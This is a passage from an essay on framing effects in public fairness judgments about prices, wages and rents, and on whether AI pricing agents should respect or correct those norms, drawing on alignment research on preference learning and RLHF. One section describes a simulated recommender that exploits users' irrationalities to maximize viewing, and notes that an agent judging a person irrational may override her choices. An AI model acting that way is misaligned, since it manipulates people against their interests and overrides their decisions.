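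Demaree-Cotton has a good reply to part of this argument. Most of the studies she reviewed used strange dilemmas with no clear answer, and research outside ethics suggests that framing affects people less when they hold strong views or have a personal stake. People's judgments about their own pay may well be more stable than their judgments about runaway trolleys, though perhaps not as stable as she hopes. She left out the disease problem because it asks for a choice rather than a moral verdict, but it supplied nearly half of McDonald and colleagues' evidence.

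### Should an agent ignore an unreliable judgment?

The fourth premise is the weakest. A philosopher who distrusts an intuition can suspend judgment, but an agent that runs a shop has to post some sign and charge some price. If it sets the public's judgment aside, it has to rely on somebody else's, perhaps its developers' or the shop owner's. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results give little reason to think that a small group of educated people would be less sensitive to wording than the public.

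How much unreliability an agent can tolerate in a judgment also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. McDonald and colleagues argue that, for moral judgments in general, a level of error that would be acceptable when little is at stake may be unacceptable when a mistake could break up a family. By the same reasoning, an agent could accept an unreliable judgment about a $3 card fee but look for better grounds before cutting the pay of a thousand workers.

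Some majorities are also too large for even a strong framing effect to reverse. In 1986, 91% of respondents objected to a landlord who exploited a tenant's reluctance to move. If a kinder description lowered that by 29 points, 62% would still object. An agent that follows the majority would reach the same verdict, because wording changes its verdict only when the share who object crosses 50%.

A more defensible version of the premise is that an agent should not treat a judgment that depends on wording as a sufficient reason to act. The agent should look for a reason that applies under both descriptions, which is close to what Sinnott-Armstrong originally asked of people who rely on intuitions. Correcting a judgment therefore requires finding such a reason as well as removing the influence of the wording. The agent could still have other reasons to go along with public opinion, such as the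 value of predictable norms.

### Which verdict to correct toward

An agent that judges the shop's two signs the same way still has to choose whether to condemn both or accept both. Likewise, in Schelling's exercise, a government could consistently give the larger tax difference to the rich, give it to the poor, or make it equal for both.

If an agent averages the judgments, its answer still depends on wording, because the average changes with the descriptions included. If 71% object to a price under one wording and 42% under another, the average is 56.5%, a majority against it. Suppose a third sign just lists the two prices and only 20% object. The average of all three is about 44%, so the majority is now in favor, even though the price hasn't changed.

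Evers, O'Donnell and Inbar (2022), in *Arbitrary Fairness in Reward and Punishments*, found that fairness judgments can depend on the unit in which a punishment is stated. In one experiment, participants read about two companies that had evaded taxes. The larger company was fined €75,000, or 50 days of its profits, and the smaller one €55,000, or 55 days of its profits. Participants tended to think the fines unfair to whichever company had the bigger number, which was the larger company when they saw the fines in euros and the smaller one when they saw the same fines in days.

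A later experiment tested whether people had just failed to convert the units. A supervisor gives a bonus to two workers, Brian, who earns 50 cents a point, and Max, who earns a dollar a point. Brian gets 25 points, worth $12.50, and Max gets 15, worth $15. The 813 participants rated the bonus from −50 (extremely unfair to Brian) to 50 (extremely unfair to Max), and half of them saw it converted into the other unit before they answered.

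| Unit in which people first saw the bonus | Average rating without the conversion | Average rating with the conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Money | −17.6 | −11.1 |
| Points | 3.4 | −3.4 |

The conversion reduced the gap between the groups from 21 points to about 8 but did not close it, even though everyone who saw it had the same information. The answers moved closer together from both sides, and the average of the two ratings is about −7 in both columns. The added information therefore led people to compromise between the units, but it didn't establish which unit was right. Unless the bonus is zero, Brian and Max can't receive both equal points and equal money. Making judgments consistent doesn't settle whether fairness means equal pay or equal credit for each point.

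People who endorsed a principle also showed the effect. When Evers and colleagues asked participants to set a company's fine, 61% said afterward that fines should take profits into account, but the unit still influenced the fines this group had set. Self-interest didn't prevent the effect in a game played for real money, where the lower-paid member of each pair divided a bonus. These players took about 57% of it when dividing dollars, but only 37% when dividing points. Players dividing points still took only 42% after seeing the conversion.

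Another possible standard is whatever people say when they consider both cases together, but that standard has its own bias. *Moral preference reversals*, by Sager and her co-authors, reports six studies with 719 participants, which found that the ranking of two acts could reverse. When people judged the acts separately, they rated killing one person directly to save many as worse than killing one person indirectly to save a few. When they judged the acts side by side, the ranking reversed, perhaps because the numbers saved were now easy to compare. A side-by-side comparison can expose an inconsistency, but it also makes some features of a case more prominent than others.

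A reason that doesn't mention either label could settle the matter. An agent that thinks a shop may pass on its costs should accept both signs if a card payment costs the shop $3 more than cash, and condemn both if it costs only $1 more. An agent that thinks everyone should pay the same price for the same item would condemn both signs whatever the cost. These positions are all consistent, and people who agree that wording is irrelevant can still disagree about which to adopt.

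### Two proposals for AI

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, apply the argument for correction to AI systems in general. They oppose training a system before release to match people's observed behavior, and would prefer to align it with explicit axioms. They think people are fairly good at agreeing on rational principles but rather bad at following them. Their main example is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers x to y and y to z to prefer x to z. People who accept this principle still break it, especially when they face many options, and Rodemann and colleagues think a system that copies them would only copy their failure to keep track.

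Description invariance seems a natural addition to the list of axioms. Developers could calculate a fairness score from the prices each customer pays and ignore the sign's wording, so the two signs would always score the same. But McKenzie and colleagues' study of ground-beef labels suggests that people's agreement with the axiom may be shallower than it seems.

The method that Rodemann and colleagues recommend for transitivity also faces the problem of choosing which verdict to correct toward. The system asks a person to compare options two at a time, infers every preference that follows from the answers so far, and never asks about those pairs. Suppose someone prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If the system asks about the first two pairs, it infers that she prefers x to z and ranks x at the top. If it asks about the last two, it ranks y at the top. The resulting ranking is always consistent,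 but it depends on the order of the questions. Similarly, an agent that asked the public about one framing and copied the answer to the other would condemn both or accept both, depending on which framing it asked about.

Rodemann and colleagues also tested their approach by comparing two methods of generating text, one favored by a measure based on stated criteria and the other by a measure of similarity to human writing. Among human evaluators, 66% found the first method's text more coherent and 59% found it more fluent. This supports using explicit criteria, but the evidence that the criteria were good came from human judgments, so developers who adopt axioms may still need people's reactions to check them.

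Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, reject the idea that AI should follow people's combined preferences. They want AI systems to aim for competence within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to adapt to local values only when those values meet these standards. Tolerance of bribery and of favoritism in hiring, for example, does not meet them. They leave room for a wide range of legitimate disagreements, in which no external benchmark shows that one side is right and neither side requires the system to violate these standards.

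Kazeev and Phan don't discuss the wording of prices, but their distinction between checkable errors and legitimate disagreements applies to it. Anyone can check whether two signs describe the same prices, so when they do, an agent must not tell a shopper that she would pay more under the surcharge sign. No benchmark shows whether a $3 difference for card payments is fair, so that question is a legitimate disagreement, on which Kazeev and Phan would have an AI system present the range of reasonable views. Despite its title, the paper gives an agent more reason to correct people's beliefs about prices than to overrule their sense of fairness.

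Kazeev and Phan's idea of honesty also allows some choice of labels. They would let a system write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a testimonial, and would let it choose what to emphasize, as an honest doctor would. A pricing agent could therefore advertise a cash discount if card customers really do pay the higher price. The agent would have more trouble defending its advice if it told one shopper that the card price was unfair and another that the same price was fair, since it could hardly believe both.

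Critics might say that accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are themselves the values of a particular culture. Kazeev and Phan grant that any defense of these values comes from within some tradition, but reply that each can be checked against something other than majority opinion. They also consider the objection that norms people have worked out democratically have a legitimacy that principles chosen by developers lack. They answer that a legitimate process can still produce bad norms, as when majorities have supported discrimination. This answer is most convincing when a norm harms people outside the majority. It is less convincing for a dislike of card surcharges, because many of the people who object to the fee would also have to pay it.

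## The argument for respecting settled public norms

A fairness judgment can be poor evidence of what is fair and still be good evidence of what people expect. The main argument for respecting the public's judgments relies on those expectations. It concerns lay norms, meaning fairness rules that most of the public accepts and expects others to follow, and it has four premises:

1. A lay norm leads people to expect certain behavior from sellers, landlords and employers.
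2. People make plans that depend on those expectations.
3. Breaking the norm therefore harms people and destroys trust, whatever the norm's origin.
4. An AI agent that deals with huge numbers of people has no mandate to reform their morals, so it should not cause this harm in order to replace the norm with a rule that seems better.

If all four hold, an agent should avoid surcharges wherever there is a lay norm against them, even if loss aversion is the only reason the norm exists.

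The argument does not depend on whether framing produced the norm. A country's choice to drive on the left or the right is arbitrary, but a driver who ignores the local rule endangers everyone who relied on it. The dislike of surcharges could likewise have begun as a quirk of perception and become useful later. Where shops give discounts but never add surcharges, a customer who reads $103 on a sign knows that she won't pay more than $103.

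### Expectations and plans

People expect others to follow some norms even when nobody can enforce them. Kahneman and colleagues asked how much most people would tip on a $10 meal. The average guess was $1.28 for a restaurant the diners visited often and $1.27 for one in a city they did not expect to visit again.

Respondents expected less of car mechanics. In another question, a customer had asked for an expensive new part, and the mechanic discovered that a cheap repair would do. If the customer was a regular, 60% thought the mechanic would fit the new part anyway and make more money, and 63% thought so if the customer was a tourist. Most people presumably consider this unfair, but they don't expect the mechanic to refrain. The first premise therefore gives an agent in the mechanic's position no reason to choose the cheap repair. An argument based on expectations protects people least where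 they expect unfair treatment, so an agent also needs other reasons to be fair.

The work of the economist Arthur Okun, which Kahneman and colleagues discussed, supports the second premise. Okun described "customer markets", in which sellers set their own prices, comparing prices takes buyers effort, and the same people often deal with each other again. A buyer who would otherwise spend 20 minutes a week comparing prices saves about 17 hours a year by trusting one shop. In Okun's model, customers who suspect that a seller is treating them unfairly start to look elsewhere. He thought employment worked in a similar way, governed by an "invisible handshake".

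But the norms don't always match people's plans. Okun observed that employers seldom cut the pay of car washers or stock clerks in a recession, although few people make long-term plans around such jobs. Most of the 1986 respondents found it acceptable for a landlord to pass on higher costs to a tenant who would have to move, though that tenant had surely planned to stay. The second premise is most plausible for wages and rents, and much weaker for a $3 card fee, which hardly anyone plans around.

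### How people respond to unfair treatment

If the third premise is right, people will react when a firm breaks a norm. In the 1986 surveys, 68% of respondents said they would switch to a drugstore five minutes farther away if the nearer one raised its prices while a competitor was temporarily closed. In a separate sample, 69% said they would switch if the nearer store discriminated against its older workers.

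People also gave up real money over fairness in experiments that Kahneman and colleagues reported. In one, a player proposed how to divide $10 with a stranger, who could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. Most participants were willing to give up $2 rather than accept an unfair division. In another, undergraduates could share $10 evenly with someone who had treated another person fairly, or $12 evenly with someone who had not. About three-quarters chose to share the $10, each giving up a dollar to avoid rewarding unfairness to somebody else.

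In *Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism*, Anderson and Simester (2010) studied actual purchases in a 28-month randomized experiment with a retailer and more than 50,000 customers. Customers who bought a product and later saw the retailer selling it for less made fewer purchases afterward, including of other products, and many stopped buying from the retailer altogether. Average revenue from the most valuable customers fell by more than $90, and the retailer's total profit fell by about $155,000. They found the same pattern at a second firm that sold a different kind of product.

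This experiment shows that antagonizing customers can be expensive, but it fits dual entitlement poorly because the retailer provoked the reaction by lowering a price, which the rule allows. An agent that followed the rule exactly could still have driven these customers away. Their purchases also can't show whether they thought the retailer had been unfair or simply regretted buying too early.

Price differences do not always antagonize people. *Behavioral reactions to price discrimination* reports an experiment in which customers were less likely to buy if the seller charged them more than someone else, but more likely if the seller charged them less. They seem to have cared more about their own position than about a rule against treating customers differently.

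People who reported price gouging acted on more than financial self-interest. In *Estimating the Distaste for Price Gouging with Incentivized Consumer Reports*, Holz, Jiménez-Durán and Laguna-Müggenburg (2024) gave people the chance to pay to report sellers who had raised the price of personal protective equipment. More than 75% did so, even when other people were willing to buy at those prices. They did so partly because they disliked the firms' profits or markups. Respect for the law may explain some of the rest, since 34 US states prohibit price increases during emergencies.

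Together, these studies make it likely that firms lose trust and customers when they exploit a shortage or a captive buyer. None of them compared a surcharge with an equal discount, so they provide little evidence on whether using the less popular label does harm. The risk of losing customers gives a firm a reason to behave well only if its customers find out. A pricing agent that raised prices for loyal customers without their noticing would avoid a boycott, but it would still take advantage of their trust.

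### Three kinds of stability

The argument is about settled norms, and a norm can be settled in three different senses.

| Kind of stability | What it requires | Example of a judgment that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Over time | People judge the same case the same way later | A shopper condemns a fee in May and accepts it in June, having learned nothing new |
| Across wording | People judge the same case the same way when the description changes | She condemns a $3 surcharge and accepts the loss of a $3 discount |
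| After reflection | People keep their judgment after comparing descriptions and learning the relevant facts | She sees both signs and decides that they are equally fair |

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found some evidence in a 2022 study that moral judgments are stable over time, although they asked about life-and-death dilemmas, not prices. They asked 288 people whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five, using six stories, and repeated the questions about a week later with the characters' names changed. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match. In the "footbridge" dilemma, 48% of participants changed their rating, but only 10% moved from one side of the scale to the other. In two other dilemmas, about 55% changed their rating and 16% to 20% switched sides. Participants' moral verdicts were fairly stable over a week, but the strength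 of their opinions varied much more.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that instability is worrying only when people change their minds without a reason. It also matters whether the instability is in individuals or in the public as a whole. If 15% of people switch from "unfair" to "fair" and another 15% switch the other way, the majority view stays the same. A shop can still predict how most customers will react, even though 30% of customers have changed their minds.

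A norm can be stable over time but not across wording. Suppose that every year for a decade, 70% of people who see the surcharge sign call it unfair, compared with 40% of those who see the discount sign. If almost everyone shown both signs says the shop is equally fair under either, they have rejected the distinction on reflection. Frisch's gas station problem suggests this could happen, although it was about how to pay, not fairness.

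The first three premises depend mainly on the norm being stable over time, because shoppers can rely on a norm even if they would give it up after thinking about it. But that kind of reliance is easier to satisfy, because once a shop posts both prices at the door, customers no longer have to infer from custom what they will pay. The argument then gives the shop a strong reason to warn its customers and a much weaker one to avoid the word "surcharge".

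### Do people change their minds when they hear the trade-offs?

In *Is the Price Right?*, Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2022) tested more demandingly whether the public's dislike of price surges survives reflection. In May 2021, they surveyed 7,612 Canadians and Americans. Each read two versions of a story in which a company wanted to charge five times its usual price. In one, the company did so, and in the other, the government capped the price at its old level. Participants rated each version and then, with both in front of them, chose the one they would prefer in their own country.

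Some stories also described what would happen to supply. In one, a company raised the price of a drug from $200 to $1,000, and only 30% of patients in need got it in the first year. Other companies then entered the market, the price fell to $300, and 80% of patients got the drug. With the price cap, no new companies entered, and 50% got the drug each year. In another story, a company would send extra hand sanitizer to a region with a shortage only if it could charge $20 a bottle instead of the usual $4. About 80% of customers got sanitizer if the company could charge $20, and 50% if it could not.

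| Product | Preferred the price surge without trade-offs | Preferred the price surge with trade-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 11.4% | 33.4% |
| Treadmill | 34.1% | 48.3% |
| Hand sanitizer | 14.1% | 45.9% |
| Hand moisturizer | 22.4% | 46.1% |
| All four | 20.7% | 43.5% |

Describing the trade-offs more than doubled support for letting prices rise. It also narrowed the gap between the moral ratings of people who chose the surge and those who chose the cap. Mentioning an increase in the company's own costs raised support by only about five percentage points.

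Seven months later, Elias and colleagues resurveyed 2,538 of the same people, this time describing the trade-offs to everyone. Support for the surge rose from about 20% to about 40% among those who had not read about the trade-offs before, and stayed at around 40% among those who had. But individual answers were again less stable than the totals. About 60% of returning participants chose the cap in the second survey, but only about 46% chose it both times, so roughly one in seven had moved from the surge to the cap, against the overall trend.

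The longer stories contained new facts, so the change after people heard the trade-offs was not a framing effect. Many participants had apparently objected to the surge without considering what it might do to supply, and it was reasonable for them to reconsider. However, Elias and colleagues made up the consequences and acknowledged that other outcomes were possible. In a real emergency, the shortage may end before any new supplier arrives.

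Most people still preferred the cap for every product. They rated the surge −4.28 overall on a moral scale from −10 to 10, close to their −4.39 rating for fairness to customers, even though they considered it slightly fair to the company. In the published version of the study, Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2026) concluded that "a significant divide persists" between the public's values and the utilitarian views of standard economics.

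The sanitizer story supports that conclusion better than the drug story. About 54% of participants preferred the cap on sanitizer even though it left fewer people with any. With the drug, the surge produced 110 treatments per 100 patients over two years and the cap produced 100. That gain is small if some patients can't wait a year, so someone who cared only about outcomes could reasonably have preferred the cap.

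### When a norm is correct and when it is only usual

Someone could want an agent to respect a norm because the norm is correct, because it is useful, or because people have a right to decide on it. Each reason needs different evidence.

The best evidence that a norm is correct would be that people still accept it after seeing other descriptions, learning the facts and considering objections. The norm against exploiting a tenant who can't easily move is a good candidate for passing this test. Self-interest also doesn't fully explain the rules found in the 1986 surveys. Customers, tenants and employees far outnumbered merchants, landlords and employers in those samples, yet large majorities found it acceptable for a firm to pass on its entire cost increase.

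But a norm may only record what is usual. Kahneman and colleagues found that people objected less to a price increase without higher costs if competitors had already raised their prices. The competitors' increases change what customers expect, but they don't make the price fairer. An agent that treats expectations as proof of fairness would have to conclude that the first firms to raise prices act unfairly, while those that copy them act fairly. A defender can reply that customers who know the new prices can adjust their plans. That is a good reason to give people notice, but it doesn't show that the new price is fair.

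Norms based on existing terms can also protect people who already have an advantage. In the 1986 survey's photocopying shop example, the public objected to cutting the current employee's $9 wage but accepted paying a replacement $7. This norm doesn't help someone who has just lost a job at the closed factory, and who might do better if the shop lowered its wages and hired two people. A norm that limits rent increases for sitting tenants does nothing for a family looking for its first apartment. The plans of the current employee and the sitting tenant deserve some weight, but so do the people still looking for a job or a home. An agent that measures fairness only against existing terms would overlook them.

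### When a norm is useful

A norm can be worth following even if nobody can show it is correct. A shop that doesn't exploit shortages saves its customers the trouble of checking every price and may keep their business for years. Kahneman and colleagues quoted an explanation from the ski and resort hotel industry: "If you gouge them at Christmas, they won't be back in March."

The obvious drawback of such norms is that they can prolong shortages. If demand rises and prices don't, more people want the good than can get it, and other suppliers have less reason to bring in more. Kahneman and colleagues predicted that markets would fail to clear for this reason, and noted that resort hotels usually had more demand than rooms in peak weeks. The good may then go to people who arrive first or have the right connections, who aren't necessarily the ones who need it most.

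High prices don't always direct goods to the people who need them most, since the highest bidder for a bottle of hand sanitizer may simply be the richest. In *A Price Theory of Price Gouging*, Kominers and Dworczak (2025) use this point to define price gouging. They say it occurs in a competitive market when lowering the price below the level at which supply matches demand would increase people's total welfare. In their model, differences in income can make this happen, under circumstances that match those covered by existing laws against price gouging.

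Their analysis supports the public's objections to price increases in some emergencies, but not to every price surge. The 1986 respondents also objected to a popular restaurant adding $5 to Saturday night reservations, and most people in the later survey opposed the surge in treadmill prices. An agent that respects public norms because they are useful therefore has a reason to hold down the price of scarce medical supplies during a disaster, but probably not the price of restaurant reservations. It also has to estimate how much new supply a higher price would attract, which it can't learn from surveys of fairness judgments.

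### Who has the right to decide?

The fourth premise is that people may decide for themselves which rules to live by, even if the rules they choose are mistaken or unhelpful. On this view, an agent that overrides a norm does something wrong even if its own rule is better.

Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend or value, often leaves open whose values should have authority. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values and 91% didn't refer to any specific group whose values the system should follow. Most also studied individuals rather than communities. These gaps are a problem for identifying lay norms, because even a thousand separate ratings don't show whether the raters consider a rule binding on everyone,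 or whether they belong to the public that the agent will affect.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that people have several layers of preferences, from momentary wants to lasting values, and that dealing with an AI system can change them. A shopper may be annoyed by a surcharge, want to save money, think of herself as loyal to local shops and care about honest dealing. An agent that obeys only her annoyance has chosen to give that layer authority over the others.

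Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how far and how fast a system may shift what people want. A simplified version for surcharges compares two numbers in each month t: the share of people who call surcharges unfair when the agent is in use, u(t), and the share who would do so without it, b(t). The agent is acceptable only if

|u(t) − b(t)| ≤ δ in every month, and the sum of |u(t) − b(t)| over all months ≤ B.

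Here δ limits the change in opinion at any one time, and B limits the total. If B is 12 percentage points, an agent that shifts opinion by one point and keeps it there uses up the allowance in a year. Estimating b(t) would be difficult in practice, because once most shops use the agent, few people are left whose opinions it hasn't affected.

Kanwal and Tran also require that the system not increase people's factual errors, and they allow it to help correct those errors where there is reliable evidence. This condition covers only facts, not moral disagreements. An agent could therefore tell customers that each card payment costs the shop $3, but the condition would not justify a campaign to stop them from minding surcharges. Kanwal and Tran also want people to endorse the results when they look back. That test is weak by itself, since an agent that changes someone's values may also change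 what she endorses, but the limits on influence make this less likely.

Defenders of existing norms can't use this framework to protect all of them. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that no intervention is a poor baseline when people's existing preferences reflect structural harm, such as discrimination. They offer no neutral way to identify those cases, and say that deciding which changes count as improvements requires further moral commitments. Following a norm also affects it. If an agent avoids surcharges in thousands of shops, surcharges become rarer, and customers may find the remaining ones more shocking.

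Kanwal and Tran also argue that the requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows, which suggests a better version of the fourth premise. An agent that runs one bookshop can try an unpopular sign if the owner agrees, because customers can easily shop elsewhere. An agent that sets prices for a national chain can change what a whole country regards as normal, so it needs a stronger mandate than its owner's consent. Legislators can provide one by openly permitting or banning a practice, as Australia did with card surcharges. Even then, the majority's right to decide is weaker when the decision burdens outsiders. Current tenants have a strong claim to a say in how landlords treat them, but they can't decide alone how much a newcomer should pay.

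## What AI systems learn from judgments that depend on wording

Before an agent can respect or correct people's judgments, its developers have to work out what those judgments express. Their records show what people chose or said, but not why. If more people call a price unfair under one description than under another, the difference could reflect a moral view, a mistake or both.

### Why behavior alone can't separate values from errors

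Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer what a person values from what she does. They usually assume that she does what is best by her own standards, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an AI system could infer without that assumption.

They describe a person by two things that nobody can observe. Her reward function, R, says how much she values each action in each situation. Her planner, p, turns those values into behavior and contains all her reasoning skills and biases. Together they produce her policy, π, which is what she would do in every situation:

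p(R) = π.

An AI system can at best learn how a person behaves (π), and every possible reward function R is compatible with that behavior. This is because, for any R, we can imagine a planner that produces π no matter what the person values. Even a complete record of someone's behavior therefore rules out no set of values. Armstrong and Mindermann add, using a result by Tom Everitt and co-authors, that an agent can't solve this problem by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, under some possible set of values its shortfall from the best outcome is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

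Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that this doesn't help. Take a woman who calls surcharges unfair. At least three absurd explanations of her answers are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- She values nothing, and her answers are a fixed habit.
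- She is perfectly rational, and all she values is giving exactly these answers.
- She values giving the opposite answers, and always does the worst thing by her own standards.

Any explanation has to reproduce her answers, and these three are barely more complex than that requires, so simplicity is little help in choosing between them. It also doesn't distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite, in which she approves of surcharges and reliably says the reverse of what she thinks.

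A sensible explanation needs far more detail. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. A full explanation would have to cover the size of this effect, why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine, and who is most susceptible. Armstrong and Mindermann argued, but did not prove, that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones. Their proofs about the absurd ones assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language that expresses the sensible explanation in a single character. But a developer would already have to know the right explanation to design such a language.

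Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that developers have to add normative assumptions about what people value or what counts as an error, because observation can't supply them. People rely on such assumptions all the time. They often agree about when someone is being irrational, and by the same proof, they can't have learned this from behavior alone.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) supplied assumptions of this kind by building particular errors into its model of people. They could have false beliefs or give too much weight to the present. The model represented the second error by multiplying the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means more impatience. Such a person might take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

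"Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents" uses as its main example a woman who sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and gives in. A standard model can explain her route only as a random error or a preference for donuts. When a simulated person ended up with donuts on two trips out of three, a model that allowed for temptation still gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. People shown similar routes also favored temptation as an explanation.

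That agreement makes it fairly safe to build temptation into a model as an error. People who give in to it often regret it and say so. People don't agree in this way about surcharges, because someone who condemns one may think that imposing a loss really is worse than withholding a gain. A developer who built a "loss bias" into a model in the same way would be taking a side on that question.

### A worked example with the two car dealers

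In a 1986 survey, 71% of respondents thought it was unfair for a car dealer to charge $200 above list price, and 42% thought it was unfair for a dealer to withdraw a $200 discount. For this example, we can assume that the final prices were the same.

Reward models usually compare scores on a log-odds scale, so it helps to convert the percentages to log-odds. If a share P of people say "unfair", the log-odds are ln(P / (1 − P)), which is zero at 50%, positive above that and negative below.

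- For the charge above list price, ln(0.71 / 0.29) = 0.90.
- For the withdrawn discount, ln(0.42 / 0.58) = −0.32.

The gap is 1.22, and two models can explain it:

- Moral weight: log-odds of "unfair" = −0.32 + 1.22 × L, where L is 1 if the dealer imposes a loss and 0 if the buyer only misses a gain.
- Response bias: log-odds of "unfair" = −0.32 + 1.22 × W, where W is 1 if the question describes an extra charge and 0 if it describes a lost discount.

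In these data, L and W are always equal, so both models predict exactly 71% and 42%. Surveying more people with the same questions wouldn't favor either model. But the difference between them matters if an agent working for a dealer has to raise $200 a car. Under the first model, the agent should withdraw a discount, because people think that is less wrong. Under the second, the two methods are equally fair, and the agent can choose whichever is clearer or cheaper to run.

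Other candidates fit just as well, because the 1.22 can be split between moral weight and bias in any proportion. The bias model also doesn't specify what people would say without the bias.

| Which wording distorts the answers | Log-odds without the bias | Share who would call either case unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Only the extra charge | −0.32 | 42% |
| Only the lost discount | 0.90 | 71% |
| Both, equally and in opposite directions | 0.29 | 57% |

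An agent that follows the majority would accept both of the dealers' methods in the first row and condemn both in the other two.

Researchers could narrow the possibilities by collecting more data in which the loss and the label vary separately. For instance, they could give both dealers the same old and new prices and change only which price is the list price. If the gap followed the label even when buyers lost the same amount, the simple version of the moral-weight model would be wrong.

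They could also ask people to judge the two descriptions side by side. Suppose 55% then called the extra charge unfair and 50% called the lost discount unfair. The log-odds would be 0.20 and 0, so the gap would shrink from 1.22 to 0.20. A developer might conclude that 0.20 is moral weight and the other 1.02 is bias.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that people's answers after a comparison are closer to their values than their first answers are. Someone who distrusts comparisons could say that the moral weight is still 1.22 and that people hid most of it to look consistent. Asking people which answer they stand by only adds another answer to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof already covers that answer, because a policy includes what a person would say in every situation. They also point out that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial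 as question order.

Knowing how people reached their answers might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls instead of folding. She may want to win money or to flatter her opponent by letting him win. Her call suggests the first motive if she judged his hand from the cards and expected to win, and the second if she judged it from his confidence and expected to lose. Similarly, a respondent who says that the dealer is exploiting a shortage has given a reason that could apply to both descriptions. But a developer still has to assume that the respondent's stated reason is the real one.

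Further data is still useful. A developer who assumes, for example, that considered judgments count for more than first reactions can then use the data to find out how large the moral weight is. Many people would accept that assumption, and those who don't will at least know what they disagree with.

### What an agent can do with a known bias

Even a correct account of people's errors can be dangerous. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) simulates a system that recommends one of 1,000 videos to a user each day and tries to get her to watch it to the end. Some features of a video, such as its genre, matched the user's preferences, while others, such as cliffhangers, exploited her irrationalities. Both kinds made her more likely to finish the video, but only the first kind benefited her.

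A system that maximized viewing and knew everything about its users got them to finish about 77% of the videos. It left them worse off, with an average score of −2.4, where zero stood for doing something else. A system that always chose the video the user would like best scored about +3, but users finished only 46% of its videos. Among the systems that maximized viewing, the one that started out knowing only people's preferences did the least harm.

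Gorman and Armstrong chose the formulas behind these scores, so the simulation illustrates a danger but doesn't measure it. The same danger exists for prices. An agent whose only goal is to sell cars will advertise a discount from a high list price whether the 1.22 is moral weight or bias, because customers react the same way in either case. Recording the number as a bias protects customers only if the agent's goal also rules out exploiting it.

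An agent that sincerely tries to serve people can also go wrong. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that an agent that regards a person as irrational can often do better on its own estimate of her values if it overrides her choices. Their formalism does not yet account for her interest in making her own decisions.

### Giving suspect ratings less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, developed a way to act on suspected biases during training. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model.) The full version of the formula that predicts people's choices from a reward model's scores includes a rationality parameter, β:

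P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(s(A) − s(B)))).

When β is large, people nearly always choose the answer with the higher score, and when it is zero, they choose at random. Developers normally use one value for every rating. Horter and colleagues instead give each rating its own value:

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D))).

Here D is the estimated probability that the person's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, as judged by a second language model. The threshold θ sets how high D must be for a rating to be discounted, and k sets how sharply the discount begins. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for illustration, a rating with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and counts almost fully, while one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02 and hardly counts. Because D depends on the chosen answer, a person who avoids a common bias keeps her full influence.

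To test the method, Horter and colleagues used about 30,000 questions designed to trigger known biases. Each question had a correct answer and a biased one, and they simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Mistral-7B, a small open model, chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before this training and 67.6% of the time after training with the adjusted ratings. With a fixed β, training on the same ratings reduced its accuracy to under 2%. Results from a trial with a much smaller set of questions were in the same direction, but it had only 21 test questions, so the improvement over the untrained model could have been chance.

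The improvement depended on how well the judge detected each type of bias. For the 21 types that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the trained model did over 80 percentage points better than one trained with a fixed β. For the four types on which the judge was little better than guessing, the improvement was at most one percentage point.

Several people's decisions therefore determine what counts as a bias. The designers of the test questions decide which answers are correct. The developers use labeled examples to set k and θ, and to reverse the judge's scores for types of bias it tends to score backward. The judge then applies the notion of bias it learned in training. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people said risks paternalism, but they reply that they reinterpret ratings only where long-running psychological experiments have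 shown that people choose less rationally.

This reply works for a question about probability, where anyone can check the answer. Fairness questions have no such answer, yet Horter and colleagues list framing effects and greater sensitivity to losses among the influences that can distort ratings. If 71 of 100 people say it is unfair for the car dealer to charge above list price, the judge can reach almost any verdict, depending on which raters it treats as biased.

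| Whom the judge suspects of bias | β for the 71 who say "unfair" | β for the 29 who say "acceptable" | Predicted chance that a trusted rater says "unfair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 1 | 71% |
| Those who object to the charge | 0.1 | 1 | 13% |
| Those who accept it | 1 | 0.1 | 98% |

A judge trained on psychology papers about loss aversion would probably flag the answers of people who object to the charge as biased, while one trained on consumer complaints might flag the answers of people who accept it. The method makes a model less biased only if someone already knows which answers are biased, and for fairness that is disputed.

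### Early tests on the snow-shovel question

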